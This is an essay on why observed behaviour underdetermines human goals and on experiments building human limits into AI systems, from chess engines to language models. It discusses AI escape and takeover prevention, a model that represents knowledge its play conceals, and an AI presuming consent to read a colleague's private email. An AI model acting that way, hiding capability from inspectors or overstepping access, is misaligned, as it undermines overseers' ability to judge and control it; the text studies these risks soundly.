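All three explanations perfectly predict the person's choice about the umbrella. An AI that accepted the first would see no reason to help. One that accepted the second would conclude that the person had never made a mistake, and one that accepted the third would try to prevent everything the person does.

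The obvious response is that these readings are contrived and that a simplicity prior should reject them. Mindermann and Armstrong show that it doesn't. Start from the simplest pair that fits the person. Running its planner on its reward function gives the policy $\pi$, and this takes only a short extra instruction. Each of the three pairs can then be built from $\pi$ with another short instruction, such as "give 1 point for doing what $\pi$ does". So for each of them

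$$K(\text{contrived pair})\le K(\text{simplest pair})+c,$$

where $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity and $c$ is the length of the extra instructions. In any sensible programming language $c$ is small.

A similar argument applies to the pair we would consider correct. Define the reversed planner $-p$ as the one that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi.$$

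A person who competently pursues $R$ and a person who wants the opposite of $R$ but gets everything backwards behave identically. Their descriptions differ in length by at most the few bits needed to change two signs. If that takes ten bits, a simplicity prior could favour one reading by up to about 1,000 to 1, but the choice of description language would determine which one, and no observation could change the ratio. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that this wouldn't matter for two physical theories with identical predictions, since either could be used. It matters here because the AI acts on the reward and not on the prediction.

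Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the correct pair is much more complicated than the contrived ones. They argue that it has to specify, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle questions on which people disagree, such as which choices between gambles are rational. If the correct pair needs even 100 more bits than the contrived ones, the prior favours the contrived ones by a factor of about $10^{30}$.

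Penalising computing time doesn't help either. Mindermann and Armstrong sketch a proof that the result still holds under Levin's measure, partly because a planner that ignores rewards runs about as fast as the policy itself. Even a well-measured penalty on thinking time would therefore not let an AI infer what a person wants.

Beliefs are another source of ambiguity. In Mindermann and Armstrong's example, Alice holds a very strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think Bob is bluffing, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think he has the one hand that beats hers. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this kind of uncertainty by examining what an agent might do in new conditions when its behaviour so far fits several models of the world.

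### What measured limits can rule out

Choosing between explanations that fit the behavior equally well requires an extra assumption, and the measurements in the earlier sections seem like a candidate because they rule out some planners. If a chess player misses a forced win twelve moves deep, an AI that assumes perfect planning has to conclude that the player didn't want to win. An AI that uses a measured search depth of perhaps five steps can instead conclude that the player didn't see the win. For the same reason, a model with limited planning could explain the locked-out agent's behavior in the gem puzzle.

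These limits still don't rule out the contrived pairs. A planner that picks the highest immediate reward looks only one step ahead, and a planner that ignores rewards doesn't look ahead at all, so both are well within any human limit. A designer could exclude these two by requiring the planner to search the way people do, with the measured depth and habit of stopping at large losses. But the reversed planner also meets that requirement, because it can change the sign of the reward at the start and then run the same search, using the same memory and time and looking at the same squares on the board.

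The measurements also depend on assumptions about goals. A digit-span test measures a person's limit only if they were trying, so interpreting the score requires the kind of assumption that the AI was supposed to get from the measurements.

It would be simpler to assume that people tend to act in favour of what they want. Mindermann and Armstrong call assumptions of this kind normative, and think people must share many of them, since they usually agree about what others want. This assumption would rule out a person who always acts against their own goals, but it wouldn't settle the case of a smoker who says they want to quit. Either the smoker wants cigarettes and the talk of quitting is insincere, or they want to stop and keep failing. Both readings treat the smoker as broadly competent, with words or actions that go against what they want in only one small part of their life. Measurements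 of memory span or search depth don't help much here, because lighting a cigarette takes no planning.

Resource-rational analysis might make some planners more plausible than others by explaining a bias as the best use of limited thought. Mindermann and Armstrong doubt that this would work in practice. Many biases would be optimal only in the environments where people evolved, so the argument would have to assume that human goals are the same as evolution's.

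### Kosoy's reply

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, an essay by Kosoy, disputes the conclusion that behaviour can't reveal goals. It accepts that one can always invent a utility function that rewards a policy for being exactly what it is. But it proposes measuring how much of an agent a system is, relative to a given goal, in a way that gives such invented functions low scores. The measure is roughly how unlikely a random policy is, in bits, to achieve the goal as well as the person does, minus the number of bits needed to describe the goal.

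Suppose a person's real goal takes 500 bits to describe, a random policy has probability $2^{-2000}$ of doing as well at that goal as the person does, and describing everything the person does takes 10,000 bits.

| Supposed goal | Bits of success | Bits to describe the goal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real goal | 2,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Doing exactly what this person does | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
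| The opposite of the real goal | About 0 | 500 | −500 |
| Nothing at all | 0 | A few | Just below 0 |

The contrived goal scores zero because describing it takes as many bits as the person's success at it adds. The reversed goal scores even lower, since almost any random policy would achieve it better than this person does. The gaps between the scores are large enough that the ranking would stay the same if a different description language shifted each score by a few hundred bits.

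This is consistent with the theorem because it adds a normative assumption, that a good account of someone's goals makes them look effective, which seems sensible. Kosoy has conjectured, but not proved, that a measure of this kind would identify the goals of a real agent. The smoker is a harder test. A goal that includes cigarettes makes the smoker look more successful and takes only a few more bits to describe, so inference using the measure may well treat the addiction as something the smoker wants. Boltzmann rationality led to the same mistake with the habitual route to work.

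Human limits could help here if the measure compared success with what a person with limited thinking time could achieve. Kosoy suggested something similar in an earlier online discussion, treating irrationality as limited computing power combined with odd starting beliefs. In Kosoy's example, a sick person with no time to think chooses a homeopathic pill, but chooses a conventional one after working out what the evidence implies. The second choice shows that the person wanted to get well all along. The method requires cases in which people think for a long time, and it assumes that their longer thought is a better guide to what they want.

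### No feedback

Jessica Taylor, who proposed the quantilizer, doubted in the same discussion that any such plan would work. It requires a model of human imperfections as well as of rational behaviour, which Taylor expected to involve a huge amount of work closer to psychology than to decision theory. Worse, nothing would reveal that a procedure had extracted the wrong values, whereas researchers can see and correct a wrong prediction of what a person will do in the next hour. They would therefore have to get the cognitive science right at the first attempt.

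Kosoy replied that if a designer could specify what success in that research looks like, the designer could leave the research to the AI. Kosoy argued that if we met intelligent aliens with strange biases, enough people studying them for long enough would surely come to understand what they valued, and that whatever those people did could in principle be made precise. Kosoy agreed that testing the result would be very hard. Christiano, who also took part, doubted that people have a fixed set of preferences to find. A committee's decisions, for example, may result from a muddled compromise that serves no single goal.

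The theorem strengthens Taylor's already strong point. Researchers usually judge a model of human limits by how well it predicts behavior, but the correct pair and the reversed pair predict equally well, so even perfect predictions in the chess or highway examples would not show which pair is correct. Laboratory tasks can supply some of the missing feedback. An experimenter can give people a goal, hide it from the program, and check whether the program recovers it, as Jacob and colleagues did with simulated agents. If a program passed this test with real people, its assumptions about human limits would have worked for goals that people adopt for an hour in return for a few dollars. Applying those assumptions to a career or a marriage would still require trusting that people fall short of their own goals in the same way there.

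## Tests of AI systems given human limits or human habits

Several groups have also built human limits into language models and game-playing programs to test whether these systems then behave more like people. The result often depends on which behaviour the researchers compare, and few of the limits came from measurements of people.

### Capping memory and speed

The most literal proposal is to limit an AI's memory and speed to human levels. The title of Trazzi and Yampolskiy's *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) refers to the deliberate errors that help chatbots pass for people. They hope that an AI no more capable than an average person would be unable to escape control or persuade anyone to change its code. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) notes that this approach assumes AI tends to pass human performance soon after reaching it.

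Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggest giving an AI about ten million bits of storage. Alan Turing called this a practicable size for a machine in 1950, and they take it to be enough for an AI to pass as a person in conversation. They consider a thousand times as much unsafe, because the AI could then store a copy of the English Wikipedia. The AI's short-term memory would hold two or three 64-bit pointers to long-term memory, fewer than the seven chunks in Miller's estimate, which they cite. It would also pause for complex images, which take the brain up to 100 milliseconds to process, and would take longer to choose when there were more options, as people did in the lamp experiments.

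The delays come from experiments on people, but the storage figure is Turing's guess and is probably too small. Mollica and Piantadosi's best estimate is that knowing English alone takes 12.5 million bits. The delays would slow the AI's answers without making its reasoning worse, since a computer can do billions of operations while it waits. Trazzi and Yampolskiy see a related problem with capping operations per second, since an AI might use each operation more efficiently than the brain does.

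They would therefore add human biases as well, such as underestimating how long plans take. They hope this bias would spoil an attempted takeover, but people who share it have carried out many coups. They did not build such a system, and they concede that an AI so heavily constrained might not be generally intelligent.

### Language models that forget

Other researchers have built memory limits into AI systems and tested them on a small scale. Current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that has access to every earlier word in its input, whereas people forget the exact wording of a sentence within seconds. If perfect memory is part of what makes language models unlike people, one that forgets should be a better model of a human reader.

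The usual test checks how much a model's surprisals improve predictions of the time people spend reading each word. A word's surprisal is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the word based on the words before it, and people tend to read surprising words more slowly. A separate test checks what the model has learned about grammar by measuring whether it gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair.

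For *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction* (2025), Thamma and Heilbron trained small transformers on ten million words, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years, and gave words less influence the further back they were. Models that began to forget at once learned worse than models with perfect memory and made many spelling errors. Thamma and Heilbron then added a buffer that kept the last three to seven words intact, to imitate people's brief memory for sounds. With the buffer, the forgetful models scored one percentage point higher on grammar than models with perfect memory, and 2.3 points higher after training on 100 million words. But the forgetful models were worse at predicting reading times, both for 181 people who pressed a button to see each word and for ten people whose eye movements researchers had tracked.

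Thamma and Heilbron took the buffer's length from research on human memory rather than fitting it to the reading times. But they added the buffer after the first version failed, and they tried 12 combinations of buffer and forgetting rate. They discuss a 2024 study by De Varda and Marelli that did fit the forgetting rate to reading times. Predictions improved, but the best rate was so small that an AI built with it would forget almost nothing.

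*Beyond Static and Linear* (Bu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of forgetting across two model sizes, three sets of training text and six collections of reading times. No model with limited memory predicted reading times significantly better than one with perfect memory in any setting. Models whose layers could each use only the last two, three or five word pieces did significantly worse in every setting. In the most promising models, forgetting depended on which words came in between, not just on distance. One of these ranked first in five of the six settings, but it had learned how much to forget by training on text, not from human measurements.

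Bu and colleagues also compared a constant memory limit with one that loosened during training, as a child's memory grows. In one model, the loosening limit improved grammar learning but made predictions of reading times worse. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) favours models that predict words much as a table of short phrases would. Both this finding and the poor results for short windows may be right, because a model can predict words this way without having a short memory.

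Designers therefore have little reason to impose a memory limit on a model meant to predict how people read. They have a better reason if the model must learn from very little text, but Thamma and Heilbron expect the benefit to shrink when models train on the billions or trillions of words that developers now use.

### Weakening a chess engine

Limiting a chess program's search depth is the standard way to make it beatable. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) tested 15 versions of the engine Stockfish, each limited to a different depth. It measured how often each version chose the move a person had played, using about 500,000 positions from online games in each of nine skill ranges. Stronger versions predicted the moves of players at almost every level, including fairly weak players, better than weaker versions did.

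This is evidence against the idea that a machine given a human search depth will play like a human. The planning experiments suggest that it fails because a depth estimated from people should be used with the evaluation and oversights that the researchers fitted alongside it. Stockfish limited to a shallow search still uses its own evaluation and overlooks nothing within that depth, so it makes mistakes in different places than a person does.

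McIlroy-Young and colleagues built an alternative, Maia, which learns to predict human moves and does no search. They trained nine versions on players of different strengths, and each version was best at predicting players near the level it was trained on. Maia's mistakes come from the games in its training data, so its designers didn't have to choose a memory size or a search depth.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3, the newest version, matches 57.1% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for the original. Perfect prediction is impossible because, as *Maia-2* (2024) points out, the same player will not always choose the same move in the same position. Maia-3 represents a player's Elo rating as a mixture of two learned lists of numbers, one for a rating of zero and one for 5,000, so a rating of 1,500 is 70% the first and 30% the second. *Increasing Skill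 Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) finds that the network uses deeper attention layers as the rating rises. The rating setting changes how the network computes its answer, but it does not correspond to any measured human capacity.

### Playing weakly while knowing better

A program that plays like a beginner might lack an expert's knowledge or have it and not use it. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied this in Maia-2, which has a similar setting for the player's rating. They collected over a million positions in which the program blunders at its lowest rating setting but finds the best move at higher ones.

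They then trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to the queen, from the program's internal activity. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed with the setting. The program represented a threat to its queen about as well when it went on to ignore the threat as when it responded.

The researchers then retrained only the last layer, which holds 8.2% of the program's parameters, to pick the best move in positions that involved a particular concept. When the program was set to play at a rating below 1,200, retraining raised the share of new positions in which it found the best move from 14.4% to 82.8%. Without retraining, strengthening the internal features linked to a concept raised the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for strengthening random features.

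The result shows that imitating a weak player's moves need not limit what a system has learned. An inspector who judged Maia-2 by its play at the lowest setting would badly underestimate what it could do after modest retraining. The result doesn't show that Maia-2 had any ability beyond its highest setting, because the researchers chose positions it could already solve at that setting.

### Search anchored to human moves

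Programs that only imitate strong players tend to play worse than those players. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) added a search that looks for better moves but stays close to the imitator's. In chess and Go, they used a standard search method in which the imitator's probabilities guide which moves the program explores, and one setting controls how strongly. Earlier mathematical work showed that this search approximately maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty for departing from the imitator.

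The table gives the percentage of human moves that the program predicted correctly, with 50 simulated lines of play per move. A higher anchor setting keeps the search closer to the imitator.

| Players predicted | Imitator alone | Anchor 10 | Anchor 5 | Anchor 2 | Anchor 1 | Anchor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1,100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1,500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
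| Chess, rated 1,900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

A little search made the programs both more human-like and much stronger, and they could win more than 85% of games against the imitator alone. This fits the idea that people plan as well as recognise patterns. The best setting was 5 for the two weaker groups of chess players and 2 for the strongest, so the best setting depends on whom the program is imitating. The researchers found these values by trying several and comparing the results with human moves, not by running a separate experiment on people.

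They also tested the idea on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move at the same time and need one another's cooperation. The program maximised its expected score minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from an imitator. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it predicted human moves as well as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of the imitator. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it scored about 5% more than a search without this penalty and also predicted people better. In games among a mixed group of programs, this version won an average of 32.9% of the points, the search without the penalty won 31.3%, and the imitator won 7.9%. A small penalty for departing from human play therefore helped, perhaps because some of the other programs also played like people.

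These experiments show that the permitted distance from human behaviour can be a useful setting, but they don't establish a value that works in general. The Diplomacy researchers could choose between 0.1 and 0.001 based on whether they cared more about resembling human play or scoring points. A designer worried about an error in the reward would need some other basis for choosing.

### Search time taken from people

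The chess program Allie uses human measurements more directly. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained it on 91 million online games to predict a player's next move, how long the player will think about it and who will win. Allie then searches longer in positions where it expects a person to think longer. The number of simulated lines is

$$N = \lfloor c\,t \rfloor,$$

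where $t$ is the predicted thinking time in seconds and $c$ is a constant. Zhang and colleagues set $c$ so that Allie would search 50 lines per move on average. If people took five seconds on average, $c$ would be 10, and a position that would take them 12 seconds would get 120 lines.

Allie therefore follows people in how it divides effort between positions, within a total set by its designers. Its predicted times correlate with people's real times at 0.70, so the division is fairly accurate. The designers tested Allie in thousands of games against people of different strengths, in which it was meant to match each opponent's level.

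| Program | Average gap from opponents' rating | Rating achieved against players near 2,500 | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Maia | 146 | 2,138 | 51.6% |
| Allie without search | 127 | 2,136 | 55.7% |
| Allie, 50 lines for every move | 80 | 2,318 | 55.9% |
| Allie, lines set by thinking time | 49 | 2,528 | 55.9% |

Using human thinking times brought Allie's strength much closer to its opponents' but did not help it match more of their moves, so measuring only matched moves would have missed the benefit. Maia-3 later matched more moves than Allie with less than a quarter of the parameters and no search, which shows that a model can make human-like moves without search. *Matilda* (2026) uses evaluations from an engine's search as evidence about which of a human model's candidate moves a person will play.

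Allie is the most encouraging example of using measured human effort in a machine. It needed only people's relative thinking times, so nobody had to convert seconds of thought into a number of brain operations. But Zhang and colleagues trained it on blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game, and they acknowledge that slower games are harder to model because there is less data.

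### Priors transferred by training

A designer can also try to give a network human-like assumptions before it sees its main data. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2025) starts with a prior over simple artificial languages, in which structures such as repetition and nesting have short descriptions. McCoy and Griffiths sample many languages from this prior and train a network to learn each one from a few examples. This training gives the network starting weights that make it easier to learn the languages the prior favours.

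The network then learned new artificial languages from a few examples about as well as a Bayesian program that uses the prior explicitly, and far faster. It could also learn from millions of words of English, which would be impractical for the Bayesian program, and did slightly better than an ordinary network of the same kind. This is a practical way to give a network a prior that is too hard to compute with directly. But the prior came from earlier theories of how people might represent languages, so the experiment shows how to transfer a prior, not that people have it. *The Human Kernel* estimated its prior from people's guesses, but only for curves.

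Centaur learns from human choices instead of using an explicit prior. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model with 70 billion parameters on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, it predicted the choices of people whose data it was not trained on better than specialised psychological models did. It also did well on some tasks with new stories or altered rules.

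Critics of Centaur doubt that it shares the processes behind the human choices it predicts. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test in which people manage about seven. When told to respond as fast as possible, it gave reaction times of a millisecond, which no person could achieve. Wei Liu and Nai Ding gave it misleading instructions and found that it often still gave the answers people had given to the original task, so it may have learned which answers usually follow a certain kind of text.

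These failures matter a great deal for building a machine with human limits, because training on ten million human choices did not give Centaur a human memory span. They may not matter much for predicting choices in familiar experiments.

### Human biases in alignment training

Some researchers use findings about people to change how they train or instruct a model, and judge the result by its usefulness. One example is humanline, a change to alignment training described in Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*. People tend to overweight rare outcomes and underweight common ones. Sijia Liu, Niklas Muennighoff and Kawin Ethayarajh argue that the most successful training methods accidentally treat a model's outputs in a similar way, and that developers could do this deliberately.

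Humanline imitates this distortion by putting uneven limits on how far training can change the model's predictions. It also regularly replaces the reference model with a more recent copy of the model in training. In an instruction-following test, a model trained on a fixed set of data beat GPT-4 Turbo just over 15% of the time. With humanline, it won about 25% of the time, as often as a model trained with a method that keeps generating new data and needs much more computing. On a set of mathematics problems, humanline matched that method's accuracy of about 59% while sampling new training problems 64 times less often.

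The shape of the distortion comes from research on humans, and the evidence for the method is that it improves performance. This improvement doesn't show that the trained model perceives probabilities as people do, and Chicago Booth notes that the link to human bias is only one possible explanation for the results.

Updating the reference also lets the AI drift away from human behaviour, which the reference was meant to prevent. Suppose the first reference is the clerk who pays one doubtful invoice in 100, and training can at most double the odds of an action before each update. The AI's odds of paying start at 1 to 99 and could reach 1,024 to 99 after ten updates, a probability of 91%, even though the AI never moved far from its latest reference.

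Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, apply the idea of a budget for thinking to moral decisions. Their ideal is whatever the people affected would agree to in a fair negotiation, but simulating a negotiation takes a lot of computation. They suggest an AI follow simple rules in ordinary cases and simulate the negotiation when a case is unusual and the stakes are high.

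In one of the researchers' cases, a stranger offers Hank a million dollars to replace a flower in his absent neighbour's garden with a plastic one. In another, the stranger offers him ten cents to pour concrete down the neighbour's drains. A rule against interfering with other people's property forbids both, but the researchers say Hank may accept the first offer because the neighbour would presumably agree in return for a share of the money.

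They then wrote 240 similar cases about AI assistants and gave them to four models with different instructions. Models told to follow rules used few tokens and did well on easy cases but poorly on hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly always right but used the most tokens. Models told to choose a method first fell between the two in both accuracy and token use. They chose according to a written instruction about stakes and novelty, and the researchers did not use any measurement of how long people think about moral problems to set the budget.

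The researchers also wrote the correct answers themselves, and in every hard case the correct answer was to break the rule. One case is about whether an AI should open a colleague's private email archive to save a project worth $1.2 million in bonuses. The colleague might well agree but is unreachable, so the AI would be deciding on their behalf. An AI that needs access to complete a task could become very good at finding reasons to presume consent. The experiment does not test for this, because the models only had to answer yes or no.

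### Unfamiliar positions and stronger search

Tests on typical behaviour are also weak evidence about rare actions. Maia-3 and Allie share a test set of 884,049 chess positions from ordinary online games, which excludes opening moves and moves made in a rush. Suppose a program gives a total probability of one in 100,000 to moves that no player would ever make. If it sampled one move from its predictions in each test position, about nine of the moves would be of this kind. They would change its accuracy by about a thousandth of a percentage point, while the uncertainty in the reported scores is a tenth of a point. But a reward-seeking program could deliberately choose such a move with a divergence of about 17 bits from those predictions. Cohen and colleagues' theorem relies on this weakness.

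Zhang and colleagues tested whether Allie still followed the rules in unfamiliar positions, using games made of random legal moves. Its preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time. When the king was in check, which leaves few legal moves, the figure fell to 96.6%, compared with 100% in check positions from human games. So even on a question with a clear right answer, Allie made more errors when the positions stopped looking like human games. There is no similar test of whether it chooses moves as a human would in such positions, because people rarely reach them.

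The anchored searches give some idea of what happens under stronger optimisation. When Jacob and colleagues loosened the anchor from 5 to 0.5, the program's accuracy for players rated 1,100 fell from 51.3% to 47.4%. The search used only 50 simulated lines, and its reward, winning at chess, has no errors to exploit. A harder test would keep the anchor fixed, increase the search a thousandfold and give the program a slightly wrong reward, to see whether it found high-scoring moves that no person would make. The anchor failed in the silent teacher experiment, which is closer to such a test than any of the chess experiments.

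### The capability that a human limit gives up

A human-sized limit can make a chess program much weaker. Monroe and colleagues used the architecture behind Maia-3 in two ways. One version, trained on human games, plays like a person of a chosen rating. The other, trained for the engine Leela Chess Zero, added more than 100 Elo points to a program that was already far stronger than any human, enough to score about 64% against the earlier version. Leela then beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments. The two versions share a design, so the difference in strength comes from what they learned and how much they search. Engines like Leela examine tens of thousands to millions of positions before a move, while Allie averages 50 simulated lines.

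Human limits do no harm in an AI sparring partner, because a student doesn't want an opponent who always wins, but they would remove most of the reason to use an AI as an adviser. Their effect also depends on whether the AI has to fit in with people to succeed. In Diplomacy, weakly anchoring the program to human play raised its score, whereas a chess engine gains nothing from making moves its opponent finds natural.

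Caps on memory would reduce an AI's abilities far more than caps on search. Maia-3 only predicts chess moves, yet at 16 bits per parameter its 79 million parameters take up about 1.3 billion bits. That is more than 100 times what Trazzi and Yampolskiy would allow a generally intelligent machine. A language model that could see only the last five words could not compare a clause on page 3 of a contract with one on page 90. People do this by turning back to page 3, so letting a memory-limited model reread would restore much of the ability and much of the risk.

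Developers would have a strong incentive to remove a limit this burdensome. If the limit is only a setting that makes a capable model play badly, removing it may take little work, as Jiao and colleagues found when they retrained one layer of Maia-2.
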